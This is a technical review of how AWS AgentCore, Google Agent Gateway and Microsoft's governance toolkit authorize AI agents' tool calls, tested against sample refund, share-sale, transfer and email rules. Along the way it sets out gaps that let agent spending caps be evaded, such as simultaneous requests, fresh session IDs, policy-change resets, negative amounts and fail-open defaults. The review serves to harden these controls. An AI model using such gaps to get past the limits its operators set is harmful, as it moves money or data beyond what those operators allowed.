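forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"BankTarget___send_money",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum dollars for (dollars: Long), (pos: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"BankTarget___send_money"::request{
          input.amount: dollars, eventResource: resource
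        } && tp(pos)))) == spent
    && spent > 5000
};
```

The middle lines find every transfer request in the past 24 hours and add up the amounts. `tp(pos)` attaches each amount to its position in the log, so that two transfers of $2,000 are both counted. The last line applies the prohibition if the total is above 5,000. The tool also needs an ordinary permit.

Changing the word `request` to `response` changes the outcome:

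| Check | Total of responses | Decision | Total of requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First transfer | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second transfer | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third transfer | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

A response enters the log only after the tool returns. All three checks happen before then, so under a rule that totals responses, the total is zero each time and $6,000 leaves the account. A request counts as soon as the engine checks it. Under a rule that totals requests, the third check therefore includes the two earlier requests and the current one, and the engine refuses the third.

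With this policy, the response version would fail even if the agent waited for each transfer to finish. The current transfer has no response yet, so the totals at the three checks would be $0, $2,000 and $4,000, and all three transfers would pass. A single transfer of $50,000 would also pass. Adding the current amount to the response total would fix the problem for consecutive transfers but not for simultaneous ones.

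AgentCore allows only one authorization request at a time in each session, but this does not prevent the problem. The engine decides before the tool runs, so it can finish all three checks while the first transfer is still in progress.

Other vendors have the same problem. Privy, which signs cryptocurrency transactions, updates its running totals only after signing and warns that simultaneous requests may all pass. It describes its limits as a way to prevent disasters and recommends also capping each transaction.

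Because the engine sums requests rather than completed transfers, a transfer that it allows but the bank's server rejects still counts towards the cap for 24 hours. Overcounting is safer than undercounting, but a few failed attempts at a large transfer could use up a day's allowance. AWS says that the engine records a request event for each *authorized* request, which suggests that transfers the engine refuses don't count. This is worth testing, because if they did count, an agent that kept retrying a refused transfer could block its own later transfers.

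If the transfer tool accepts negative amounts, a call for minus $4,000 lowers the total and allows another $4,000 in transfers. A second forbid rule, for amounts of zero or less, prevents this only if a refused call leaves no request in the log.

### Policy sessions

The cap applies to each policy session separately. According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, the client program creates a session ID and sends it in a header with its requests. The first request with a new ID starts a session, which expires after 24 hours without activity.

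When the agent runs on AgentCore Runtime, the client sends the ID only with its first request to the gateway. AgentCore then puts the ID and the caller's identity into a signed token that accompanies the agent's tool calls, and programs along the way can't alter the token. The model can't influence the ID because it writes only the tool's name and arguments.

However, the client program can start a new session with no history by sending a new ID. If it follows AWS's recommendation of one session per conversation, an employee who reaches the $5,000 cap can open another chat and transfer another $5,000, perhaps without meaning to evade the cap. AWS warns that these limits are not a security control against a caller who controls the session ID.

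When an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, AgentCore ends the engine's open temporal sessions, and the next request in each one fails with an HTTP 409 error. The client then has to start a new session, without the earlier history. In AWS's launch example, any policy change ends the sessions, so it is safer to assume that it will.

When the history is empty, the share-sale rule refuses every sale until someone approves it again, because the rule is a permit that depends on a past event. The transfer cap is a forbid that depends on past events, so its total restarts from zero. An administrator who edits an unrelated temporal policy at noon therefore lets every user transfer up to another $5,000.

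AWS's descriptions differ on what happens if the client sends no session ID. The launch example says that AgentCore generates one. The developer guide says that it doesn't, and that the request fails if the engine contains a temporal policy. Failure is much better for a spending cap, because if every request got a new ID, each transfer would be the first in its session, and a $5,000 cap on the total would stop only single transfers above that amount.

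A gateway without sign-in has no identity to attach to the session, so all callers who send the same ID share one history. One person's transfers then count against another's limit.

### A daily cap across sessions

The third test rule limits transfers over a day, no matter how many conversations they come from. A temporal policy cannot express this directly, because it can only read the current session. A partial workaround, which AWS suggests for daily budgets, is to give each user a stable session ID, such as a hash of the user's ID, so that all the user's conversations share a history.

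This works if the company controls the client program and every request carries the right ID. The total then covers the past 24 hours. If the rule means a calendar day, the policy will refuse a 9 a.m. transfer because of one made at 5 p.m. the day before. AWS plans to add windows tied to clock time, according to InfoQ.

A policy change still causes a reset. The client has to switch to a new session, but a program that always derives the same session ID from the user's name may not be able to. Each session also allows only one authorization request at a time, so a user running several agents at once may have to wait for checks. AWS advises keeping sessions narrow for this reason, but a daily cap needs broad ones.

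A company-wide cap is harder still, because each user's history is separate even under the same session ID. Totals are also separate for each gateway, since each condition matches only events on the current gateway.

AgentCore's rate limits, which AWS launched with temporal policies, don't depend on sessions. An administrator groups traffic by caller, target or tool and sets a limit for each group, according to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*. The gateway can identify callers from the claims in their tokens, so opening a new conversation doesn't reset the count.

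But rate limits can't measure dollar amounts. AWS's *Rate limit metrics* lists three things they can measure: requests per second or minute, tokens per minute for traffic to language models, and simultaneous connections. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* specifies that every request counts as one unit, so a transfer of $5 uses as much of the limit as one of $5,000. Even with a limit of one transfer a minute, an agent could make 1,440 in a day, and a policy would have to cap each at $3.47 to keep the total under $5,000.

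A connection limit is more useful. If each caller may have only one open request to the transfer tool, the gateway rejects the second and third of three simultaneous transfers. The same limit would narrow the gap in the one-sale-per-approval rule, but a very quick second sale might still get through because the engine records each response shortly after the call completes.

Rate limits also fail open by default, so a request goes ahead if the rate-limit service is down or the gateway can't determine which group the request belongs to. They work well for stopping an agent that is stuck in a loop, but they are a poor way to protect a bank account. AWS advises against relying on them alone for security.

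The transfer tool is a better place than the temporal policy to enforce a hard daily cap, because it can check the day's total and record the new transfer in a single database transaction, whichever session or gateway the call came through. The temporal policy is still useful in front of the tool because it stops a runaway agent within one conversation.

### Outside email after a confidential file

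Event history also helps a little with the fourth test rule, on unreleased financial results. AWS describes a temporal policy that forbids a hospital agent from sending outside notifications after it reads a patient's chart. A company could similarly forbid email to outside addresses after a document tool returns a file labeled "unreleased".

The policy catches a paraphrase of the results, which a search for phrases would miss. It also blocks harmless email, such as a reply to a client about lunch, for as long as the file remains in the history. It has no effect if the user carries a summary into a new conversation. In a long session, the file drops out of the history after 24 hours, though its text may still be in the model's input.

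### Quotas and boundaries

AWS sets these quotas:

| Quota | Value |
|---|---|
| Temporal policies per engine | 25 |
| Temporal operators per policy | 3 |
| Longest time window | 24 hours |

An engine can hold 1,000 policies in total, so temporal rules are scarce when many teams share a gateway. The 24-hour window rules out weekly and monthly budgets, as well as approvals that last over a weekend.

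The gateway and all its targets must be in the same AWS account and Region, which may exclude the many large companies that keep separate accounts for separate departments. AWS states that temporal policies do not control requests between a gateway and an agent on Runtime in another account or Region. They also do not work across a chain of services unless each service forwards the signed token that carries the session. AgentCore's own services do this automatically, but a company has to add code to any of its own gateways or clusters in the chain. The gateway's role also needs an IAM permission to obtain the token, and enforcement fails without it.

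### The open-source language and the service

Dogwood is available under the Apache 2.0 licence, but the free interpreter is for testing the language, not for running authorization in production. A company that wants to run Dogwood itself has to build a log with trustworthy timestamps and authenticated events, store it durably, and keep each customer's history separate. AgentCore provides the log as part of the service. AWS has since introduced a Dogwood Local Engine.

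The two also differ in how policies are written. The open-source language has shorthand, such as `sum_within` and `count_within`, that expands into the underlying logic, while AWS's guide for AgentCore has sums and counts written out in full, as in the transfer policy above. The open-source shorthand also includes `count_distinct_within`, which counts different values, but AWS's summary of AgentCore's operators lists only `count` and `sum`.

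The rules are limited to one session because AgentCore's definition of events ties each one to the current session ID. A company with its own log could presumably define events without that tie and total a user's transfers over all conversations, but it would have to maintain the log.

### Formal analysis and errors in temporal policies

AWS acknowledges that Cedar's analysis tools, which can check a set of policies mathematically over all possible requests, don't support temporal conditions. InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language to preserve Cedar's guarantees. A company can still analyze the refund rule with these tools if it leaves that rule in plain Cedar and uses Dogwood only for rules that need history.

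AWS's private-bank example shows how much can go wrong in such policies. AWS sets out seven requirements and prints a policy for each, and several of the policies do something else:

- Total trades may not exceed $60,000 in a session. The policy adds up a cost field from price lookups, so the trades themselves don't count.
- The portfolio in a trade must be one that an earlier lookup returned. The policy compares the client's profile ID and never checks the portfolio.
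- The agent must lose access to trading after 15 minutes without contact from the adviser. The policy permits trades *unless* the adviser has been in contact within 15 minutes, which is the reverse.

Correcting these lines would not be enough, because five of the seven policies are permits for the same trading tool, and one matching permit is sufficient in both Cedar and Dogwood. With all seven in one engine, a trade of any size would pass if the agent had fetched a price in the past 30 seconds. Merging the conditions into a single permit would not work either, because they need more than three temporal operators. They have to become separate forbids, like the budget and the limit on the number of calls in AWS's developer guide.

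An administrator can look for such mistakes by running temporal policies in log-only mode and by testing sequences that should fail, including simultaneous ones. But testing covers only the sequences someone thought of. AWS Greenlight, a service in preview as of December 2026, uses automated reasoning to find conflicts between agent rules before deploying them to AgentCore's gateway. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) does not mention whether Greenlight can analyse temporal conditions.

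## Google Agent Gateway and its access rules

Agent Gateway is Google's service for controlling the network traffic of AI agents. It belongs to the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which Google called Vertex AI until April 2026. Google announced the gateway as a private preview on 22 April 2026 and made it generally available on 18 June, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Its parts have reached different stages:

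| Feature | Status | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Identity, for agents on Agent Runtime | Generally available | 22 April |
| Principal Access Boundary for agents | Preview | April |
| Agent Gateway and Agent Registry | Generally available | 18 June |
| IAM Unified Access Policies | Generally available | 31 August |
| Request tracing through the gateway | Preview | 30 September |
| Gateway for Kubernetes clusters outside Google Cloud | Limited preview | 11 November |
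| Gateway for Google's own Kubernetes service | Preview | 12 November |

The April status of Principal Access Boundary comes from Hemrajani's *What's new in IAM*, and Google may have released the feature more widely since. The November dates come from Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Google's announcements.

### Traffic into the agent and out of it

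A gateway runs in one of two modes. In Client-to-Agent mode, it handles requests from the people and programs that use an agent. In Agent-to-Anywhere mode, it handles what the agent sends to tools, other agents and web services.

The access rules apply only to outgoing traffic. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, a gateway for incoming traffic can scan a request's content but doesn't apply permissions from IAM, Google's system of accounts and roles. The rules therefore can't be used to restrict which employees may talk to a support agent, and this matters for the refund rule.

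Outgoing mode supports agents on Agent Runtime, Google's hosting service, and in Gemini Enterprise, its workplace assistant. The November previews add support for agents on Kubernetes, a common system for running programs on clusters of machines, including Kubernetes clusters on AWS and Azure. In every case, the rules apply only to traffic that the agent sends through the gateway.

### How the gateway decides on a call

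Each agent has an identity in the format of SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, and a certificate that proves it. The agent presents the certificate when it connects to the gateway. As with the signed tokens in AgentCore, nothing the model writes can change the agent's identity. Google Cloud's *Configure IAM agent policies* gives the form in which a policy names an agent:

```
principal://agents.global.org-<organization>.system.id.goog/resources/
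  aiplatform/projects/<project>/locations/us-central1/reasoningEngines/<agent>
```

In Google's rules, the principal is the agent. In AgentCore's refund policy it was Dana, the employee, so the policy could check her role. If Dana and a sales trainee use the same agent, Google's rules can't distinguish their refund requests.

Agent Registry is a catalogue of the tool servers, agents and web addresses that a company has approved. One gateway can govern up to 5,000 registered resources. To register an MCP server by hand, an administrator uploads a file that lists the server's tools and four properties of each: whether it is read-only, whether it is destructive, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it reaches the open internet.

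When a tool call arrives, the gateway reads the tool's name from the body of the request and looks up the tool's properties, such as "read-only", in the registry. In Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP*, an exercise with a public statistics server, a script requests the server's list of tools and copies the answers into the file for the registry. A "read-only" label is therefore a claim by whoever wrote the server. If a tool with that label deletes records, a rule that permits read-only tools will still let it run. For a server that belongs to another company, a list of permitted tool names is safer than a rule about labels.

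Identity-Aware Proxy (IAP), the Google service that evaluates access rules, then checks whether the agent has permission to reach the destination. Administrators can define this permission in two ways. In the older way, described in Google Cloud's *IAM policies overview*, they grant an agent the role `roles/iap.egressor` on a server, optionally with a condition on, for example, the tool name. In the newer way, they write a Unified Access Policy, also called an Access policy, which belongs to the project that contains the gateway and can hold several allow and deny rules. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* recommends using only Access policies. A matching deny rule overrides every allow rule, as a forbid does in Cedar.

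IAP also applies any Principal Access Boundary, a policy that lists the only resources an agent may reach. If the boundary for a lending agent covers only the lending department's servers, a mistaken grant on the payroll server has no effect. The boundary restricts only which resources the agent can reach, so it doesn't stop the agent from issuing too large a refund through a permitted server.

Google's own MCP servers, such as the one for its BigQuery database, require permissions of their own. According to Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management*, the caller needs both a general permission to call tools and permission to use the underlying data. This check doesn't cover servers outside Google Cloud.

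### The mortgage assistant

Google's *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* is a practical exercise from the preview period. It sets up an agent that helps a lender review mortgage applications. The agent can reach three tool servers, and the administrator gives it these permissions:

| Server | What the agent may call |
|---|---|
| Document management | Every tool |
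| Income verification | Every tool |
| Corporate email | Tools labelled read-only |

The last permission depends on a condition in Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for true-or-false tests:

```
api.getAttribute('iap.googleapis.com/mcp.tool.isReadOnly', false) == true
```

The `false` inside the brackets is the default when the registry has no such property for the tool. An unlabelled tool therefore fails the test, which is the safe result. With the same default, a condition that permits tools whose `isDestructive` property is `false` would let unlabelled tools through.

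A user asks the agent to summarise a family's tax returns for 2024 and 2025 and check their income against the lender's requirements. The agent calls the document and income tools, and the gateway allows both. The user then asks the agent to email the summary. Sending an email is not a read-only action, but the gateway is in dry run, Google's equivalent of AgentCore's log-only mode, so the email goes out. After the administrator turns enforcement on and repeats the conversation, IAP blocks the call with an HTTP 403 error, and the agent tells the user that it can't send the email.

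The rule blocks all email because its condition tests only a property of the tool, and the recipient's address is an argument of the call. Such a rule can't allow email to colleagues and block it to outsiders, so it can't enforce even the easy part of the fourth test rule, which covers unreleased results.

Each deployment gives the agent a new ID, and the old permissions don't carry over. Google names forgetting to grant them again as the most common cause of refused calls in the exercise. It also supplies a command, to run after every redeployment, that grants the agent unconditional access to every server. Running this command lets the new agent send email, because IAM grants are additive, like Cedar permits.

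An administrator who wants the ban to last can write it as a deny rule in an Access policy. If the sending tool has the name `send_email`, the condition would be:

```
destination.agent_registry.mcp_server.tool.name == 'send_email'
```

The rule could apply to a set of agents, such as every agent in the project, so that it also covers the next deployment.

The exercise with the statistics server shows two further differences from AgentCore. An MCP client must exchange a few opening messages with a server before it can call a tool, and these messages contain no tool name. Google's condition therefore permits both `search_indicators` and an empty name. A policy that permitted only `search_indicators` would block the opening messages, so the agent could not call the tool.

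The gateway also let the agent fetch the server's list of tools, which included the forbidden `get_observations`. The agent then tried to use that tool and received a 403 error twice. AgentCore would have left it off the list. The agent could find out which data existed but couldn't retrieve any, so its answer to the user was incomplete.

### The $500 limit

Whether Google's access rules can express the refund rule depends on which facts a condition can test. Google Cloud's *CEL attributes for IAM Unified Access Policies*, as of October 2026, has the full list:

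| Fact about the call | Can an Access policy test it? |
|---|---|
| Which agent is calling | Yes, as the rule's principal |
| Server and tool name | Yes |
| Declared properties, such as read-only | Yes |
| Host, path and HTTP method | Yes, for unregistered destinations |
| Arguments, such as the refund amount | Not on the list |
| The end user's identity or role | Not on the list |
| Earlier calls | Not on the list |

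The $500 limit can't be written as an Access policy. Every attribute on the list is either text or a true-or-false value, and the permitted operations don't include "less than" or "greater than". A rule can allow or deny `process_refund` for an agent, but the decision is the same for a $5 refund and a $50,000 one. The older IAM policies have a similar list of attributes, which also leaves out the tool call's arguments.

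A company could use the gateway to help enforce a $500 refund limit by offering two refund tools, one that rejects larger amounts and one with no limit, and permitting the agent to call only the first. The gateway would reliably block calls to the unlimited tool. But the first tool's own code would have to enforce the $500 limit, so this works only if the company controls that code.

The requirement that only support staff may issue refunds needs a similar arrangement. The company can build a separate agent for the support team and give only that agent access to the refund tool. Something other than the access rules must keep other employees from using that agent, such as the sign-in page of the support team's application. If the agent acts with the user's credentials, the refund tool can also check the user's role.

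### Authorization extensions

A company needs an authorization extension to check the amount at the gateway itself. The extension is a service that the gateway contacts for a decision on each request. IAP connects to the gateway this way. A company can add its own extension or buy one from a partner. Google Cloud describes an integration with Ping Identity, an identity vendor, that verifies each request based on the user, the agent, the context and a policy. That should suit the part of the refund rule about support staff.

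Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* describes two profiles, settings that determine which parts of a request a custom extension receives. An extension that enforces the $500 refund limit needs `CONTENT_AUTHZ`, which provides the headers and the body, where the tool call and its arguments are. Google's sample configuration for a custom extension uses `REQUEST_AUTHZ`, which provides only the headers, so an extension that copied it could not check the refund amount.

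With `CONTENT_AUTHZ`, the extension can read the amount and compare it with 500. It can also read the user's role if the agent forwards a signed token in the headers. The company is then running its own policy engine behind Google's gateway, and could use Cedar for it.

Such an extension needs some care:

- Google's samples set `failOpen: true` and a timeout of one second. If the service is down or slow, the call goes through unchecked. A refund limit needs `failOpen: false`.
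- The gateway encrypts its connection to a custom extension but doesn't verify the certificate at the other end. Google advises keeping the service inside the company's private network.
- A gateway for outgoing traffic can have at most four custom authorization policies. The link to IAP is one of them.
- Google doesn't guarantee the order in which several custom policies with the same profile run, so none of them should depend on another's result.

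Google also offers semantic governance policies, which can apply financial limits to a tool's arguments, but a language model judges each call.

### Approvals and daily totals

Access policies can't express the share-sale rule or the daily transfer limit. Google's documentation describes no condition that depends on earlier calls, no running total and no equivalent of AgentCore's policy sessions.

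In April, Hemrajani wrote that Google's upcoming Access policies could require a person's approval for sensitive actions. When the policies became generally available on 31 August, the release notes listed allow and deny rules, conditions and dry run, but not human approval. The documentation of the policies' components doesn't include it either.

A custom extension could enforce both rules if the company keeps the records. For a share sale, it would read the stock and quantity from the request and look in the company's database for a matching approval from the past hour. Under `CONTENT_AUTHZ`, the extension also receives responses, so it could record an approval when the approval tool returns one, much as Dogwood's log does.

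For transfers, the extension would keep each day's total in a database. To catch simultaneous transfers, it should check the total and add the new amount in one step before it allows the call. If the response shows that a transfer failed, it can subtract the amount. This total could cover every conversation and even the whole company, which AgentCore's temporal policies can't do. But the company would have to write, test and run the extension, so a check in the transfer tool is still simpler if the company owns the tool.

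### When no rule matches

The gateway denies any call that no access policy permits. This default applies to tool calls and to the agent's other outgoing traffic, which also goes through the gateway. In the exercise with the statistics server, the administrator has to grant the agent access to Google's model service, telemetry service and resource manager before turning enforcement on. If the administrator forgets the model service, the agent can't reach its language model and stops working.

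In the mortgage exercise, the gateway blocked any host that wasn't in the registry, but an Access policy can now permit unregistered destinations by host, path and HTTP method. This is convenient for an ordinary website but too coarse for an MCP server. All calls to the statistics server go to the same address, so a rule for an unregistered server like it can't separate harmless tools from dangerous ones. Google recommends registering destinations for this reason.

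A condition that checks only how a hostname ends can match unintended domains. For example, `destination.unregistered.host.endsWith('example.com')` matches `badexample.com`, which anyone could register. Using `'.example.com'` instead prevents this.

The default doesn't help when IAP fails to respond, because the `failOpen` setting also applies to the gateway's link to IAP. The mortgage exercise sets `failOpen` to `true` and leaves it there when it turns on enforcement, changing only the dry-run setting. The statistics server exercise switches it to `false` when it turns on enforcement, which is the safer setting for any company with data or systems to protect.

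### Dry run and logs

An administrator turns on dry run in the configuration of the gateway's link to IAP. The setting appears to cover all the gateway's access rules at once, whereas AgentCore can also test a single policy while the others stay in force. Google recommends trying policies in a staging environment first.

For each request, the gateway's log includes the time, destination, HTTP status, tool name and whether authorization allowed or denied the request. A ready-made dashboard groups denied requests by whether the agent was trying to reach a tool server, another agent or another address. Tracing, which is in preview, follows a request from the agent through the gateway to the service it calls.

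During the dry run with the statistics server, the gateway's log marks requests as "ALLOWED" even when they go to Google services that the agent doesn't have permission to reach yet. The refusals that enforcement would bring appear in Cloud Audit Logs instead, so an administrator who reads only the gateway's log could conclude that every rule is ready.

When the gateway enforces its rules, a refused call can produce two log entries, one with status 403 and "DENIED" and another with no status and "ALLOWED". Google explains that the second entry records only that the connection closed. A report that counts "ALLOWED" entries for a forbidden tool would therefore show refused calls as successful, so it should count only entries that have a status code.

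## Microsoft's governance toolkit and hosted gateways

Microsoft offers two kinds of control over tool calls, open-source software that a company installs in its own agents and controls inside Microsoft's hosted services. With the open-source software, the company's own program must call the policy engine, supply the facts and stop the tool. In a hosted service such as Copilot Studio, Microsoft's program does this.

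| Software | Who runs it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | The customer | Public preview since April 2026 |
| Agent Control Specification | The customer, as part of the toolkit | Public preview since June 2026 |
| External threat detection in Copilot Studio | Microsoft, which calls a checker that the customer chooses | New in September 2025, still marked as preview in February 2026 |

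### How the toolkit intercepts a call

Microsoft (2026) launched the Agent Governance Toolkit on 2 April. A developer adds it to the program that runs the agent, where it attaches to hooks that agent frameworks already provide. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*, these hooks include LangChain's callback handlers and the middleware in Microsoft Agent Framework.

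When the model produces a tool call, the hook passes facts about it to the policy engine, such as the tool's name, its arguments and the number of calls so far. The tool runs only if the engine's decision allows it. The check itself took a small fraction of a millisecond in Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026), which involved no network. The toolkit can also scan tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them, and inspect a tool's results before they go back to the model.

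Administrators can write policies in YAML (a plain-text format for settings), in Cedar, or in Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent (OPA). Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification dated 16 May, says the engine uses OPA or Cedar only if no YAML rule matches, so a Cedar `forbid` has no effect on a call that a YAML rule has allowed.

### The refund rule in YAML

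Each YAML rule has exactly one condition, which compares one fact with a fixed value. The engine sorts the rules by priority, highest first, and the first rule that matches decides. The refund rule requires several things to be true at once, so most of them have to become refusals:

```
version: "1.0"
name: refund-limit
rules:
  - name: other-tools
    condition: {field: tool_name, operator: ne, value: process_refund}
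    action: deny
    priority: 100
  - name: over-limit
    condition: {field: arguments.amount, operator: gt, value: 500}
    action: deny
    priority: 90
  - name: not-positive
    condition: {field: arguments.amount, operator: lte, value: 0}
    action: deny
    priority: 80
  - name: support-staff
    condition: {field: user_role, operator: eq, value: support}
    action: allow
    priority: 70
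defaults:
  action: deny
```

Here `ne` means "not equal", `gt` "greater than" and `lte` "less than or equal". The file suits an agent whose only tool is the refund tool. The application has to supply `user_role` from the employee's sign-in.

With this policy, Dana in support can refund $450 or $500. The engine refuses a $900 refund because `over-limit` matches first. It refuses a caller with no role because no rule matches and the default is to deny.

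Testing for the role "support" in the rule that allows refunds blocks callers who have no role. A separate rule that denies the call if the role is not "support" would miss them, because in this engine a condition on a missing fact is always false. If the last rule then allowed refunds in general, the refund would go through.

The amount has the same weakness, and the permitting rule cannot take another condition. If a support employee's call has no amount, neither amount rule matches, and the engine allows the call. A call with the text "900" instead of the number 900 might also pass, because Microsoft leaves comparisons between text and numbers to each implementation. The application therefore needs to check the arguments against the tool's schema before it sends the call to the engine.

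The hook also has to pass the right facts to the engine. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine*, the setup for Agent Framework applies the YAML rules to each incoming message, before any tool call exists. The engine receives the agent, the message, the time and a few other facts, but no tool name or amount. A separate component checks tool calls, but only against lists of allowed and denied tool names. With the refund policy, the engine would refuse every message because no rule would match and the default is to deny. If an administrator changed the default to allow, refunds of any size would go through. The company has to call the engine again just before each tool runs and include the arguments.

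### Defaults and priorities

Without the last two lines of the refund policy, the engine allows any call that no rule matches, so a sales employee could issue a $450 refund. The engine also allows every call if no policy file is loaded. When a program loads several files into one flat list, the default in the first file applies to all of them.

A default of deny doesn't help if an earlier rule matches everything. Microsoft's tutorial includes an example called `strict.yaml`, described as a production safety policy, which blocks code execution and shell commands by name and has a default of deny. But it also has a rule that matches any named tool and returns `audit`, which records the call and permits it. A call to `delete_database` would pass as long as the agent stayed within the limits on tokens, calls and confidence. Neither the default nor any Cedar or OPA policy behind it would apply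 to a named tool.

Priorities also make it risky to add rules. If another team permits every tool for its pilot project at priority 150, the engine reaches that rule before the refund limit, and Dana's $900 refund passes. The toolkit's conflict resolver has a deny-overrides setting that works like a Cedar forbid, but by default it applies the highest-priority rule.

Companies can also arrange policies in folders, with company-wide rules at the top and team rules below. Microsoft's draft prevents a team from replacing a company-wide deny rule with an allow rule of the same name. But under the draft, a team could still add an allow rule with a different name and a higher priority, and the engine would evaluate it first. A team could also drop every rule from the folders above by writing `inherit: false` in its own file. Microsoft also states elsewhere in the draft that a deny from any source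 blocks the action, which conflicts with first-match evaluation. A company that relies on folders should restrict who can edit them and test both workarounds.

The draft is also inconsistent about failures. The engine denies the call if it hits an unexpected error, which is the safe choice. But if a Cedar or OPA backend fails, the engine denies the call according to one passage, while according to another it skips the backend and applies the default, which may be to allow the call.

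### Requiring approval

In April, Microsoft described three outcomes for a tool call: allow, deny or require approval. In the May draft, YAML rules can only allow, deny, audit or block a call, and block means the same as deny. Approval is instead a setting in a separate policy object, and the standard interceptor refuses every tool call while that setting is on. The developer has to build the step where a person approves the call and the agent retries it.

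Other parts of the toolkit handle approval more selectively. An example in Microsoft's testing guide requires one person's approval for `send_email` and for any action beginning with `deploy_`. In the toolkit's Rust version, a rule can set a minimum number of approvals, and the engine returns "requires approval" for the application to act on.

The Rust version cannot enforce the $500 limit, because its conditions test only whether two values are equal. It also uses a different YAML format and evaluates rules in the order they appear in the file, even though each rule has a priority field. Microsoft's draft requires the versions for all five programming languages to behave alike, but a policy written for Python will not work unchanged in the Rust version.

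An adapter for Strands Agents uses another format. According to Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*, one rule can combine tools, callers and several conditions. Deny rules run first, and the adapter refuses a call that no rule matches. These choices are safer and closer to Cedar's.

### The other test rules in YAML

The YAML rules cannot match a share sale with an earlier approval, because a condition compares a fact with a fixed value and so can't check that both are for the same stock. The application could do the matching and pass the result as a fact named `approval_matches`, but then the application would be enforcing the rule. Requiring a person to approve every `sell_shares` call is simpler and arguably stricter, since nobody can reuse an old approval.

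The daily transfer limit has a similar problem. As of April 2026, Microsoft described policies over sequences of calls as planned but not yet available. The toolkit can count calls but cannot add up dollars. The Rust version keeps the count in the program's memory under the rule's name. All callers who share the engine therefore share one limit, a restart clears the count, and a second copy of the program starts its own count.

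Unlike Cedar, YAML supports regular expressions, which is an advantage for email. A rule can allow only a recipient that matches `^[^@,; ]+@example\.com$`, so a string with a second address hidden in it fails. Other rules can search the body for phrases, as in Cedar, but they may block harmless text. Microsoft's examples block any arguments that contain "password", which would stop an email telling a customer how to reset a password.

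### The Agent Control Specification

Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS) in June 2026. It is becoming the policy layer of version 5.0 of the toolkit, and it fixes several of the problems with the YAML rules. Microsoft presents it as providing what general-purpose policy engines lack. An engine such as OPA can evaluate a query about structured facts, but it doesn't define when in an agent's run the query should be made or what should happen after the result.

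A company writes these things down in a manifest, a YAML file that declares:

- which policies exist and which language each one uses
- at which points in the agent's run each policy applies
- which tools the agent has, with security labels for each
- which classifiers or other services gather evidence before the policy runs
- where to send a call that needs a person's approval.

A manifest for the refund agent could be as short as this:

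```
agent_control_specification_version: "0.3.1-beta"
metadata: {name: refund-agent}
policies:
  refund_policy: {type: rego, query: data.refunds.verdict, bundle: ./policy}
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    policy: {id: refund_policy}
    tool_name_from: $.tool_call.name
    policy_target: $.tool_call.args
tools:
  process_refund: {id: process_refund, type: Tool}
```

Here `pre_tool_call` is one of eight points at which a policy can apply:

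| Point | What the policy can examine |
|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Configuration, before the agent begins |
| `input` | The user's message |
| `pre_model_call` | Everything about to go to the model |
| `post_model_call` | The model's response, before the program acts on it |
| `pre_tool_call` | The tool's name and arguments |
| `post_tool_call` | The tool's result, before the model reads it |
| `output` | The final answer to the user |
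| `agent_shutdown` | A summary of the session |

At each point, the application sends ACS a snapshot, a complete set of facts about the session. ACS arranges the facts in a standard form, runs the policy and returns a verdict. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* defines five verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate to an approver, and transform, which replaces part of the data. The application then has to carry out the verdict.

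Because the input and the verdicts have a standard form, the manifest does not depend on a particular policy engine. A company can write policies in Rego, Cedar, or a custom language for which it supplies the engine. The manifest is also independent of the agent framework, so a company can use the same one with a Python agent and a Node agent. A company that moves from Rego to Cedar can keep most of its manifest but has to rewrite its policies.

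### The test rules in ACS

In Rego, the refund rule needs only one permission:

```
package refunds
import rego.v1

default verdict := {"decision": "deny"}

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
  input.tool.name == "process_refund"
  input.snapshot.user.role == "support"
  input.policy_target.value.amount > 0
  input.policy_target.value.amount <= 500
}
```

The permission applies only if all four conditions hold, so the default denies the call if the role or the amount is missing. An amount sent as the text "900" also fails, because Rego ranks any text above any number. This version has neither of the gaps in the YAML policy.

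The policy author is still responsible for the `default` line. Microsoft calls ACS "fail-closed", meaning it denies a call if something breaks, such as when the tool name is missing. The term does not cover calls that match no rule. An example email policy in Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* allows by default and denies only recipients at `@example.net`. The stated reason for a denial is that the recipient is external, but the policy would allow an email to any other outside company.

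The share-sale rule works if the application includes recent approvals and the current time in the snapshot:

```
verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
  input.tool.name == "sell_shares"
  some approval in input.snapshot.approvals
  approval.stock == input.policy_target.value.stock
  approval.shares == input.policy_target.value.shares
  input.snapshot.now - approval.time <= 3600
}
```

The third line searches the list for an approval that satisfies the lines below it, and 3,600 is one hour in seconds. Unlike AgentCore's temporal policies, ACS keeps no history of its own, so the developer has the extra work of providing a reliable record of approvals. But that record can cover every conversation, and an approval can come from a manager's own account.

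The same applies to the daily transfer limit. The application can take the day's total from the company's database, and Rego can add the new amount and compare the sum with $5,000. This total covers all sessions, whereas AgentCore's totals cover only one. Simultaneous transfers could still exceed the limit, since three snapshots taken at the same moment would all show the old total. To prevent this, the application has to reserve each amount in the database before it asks for the next decision.

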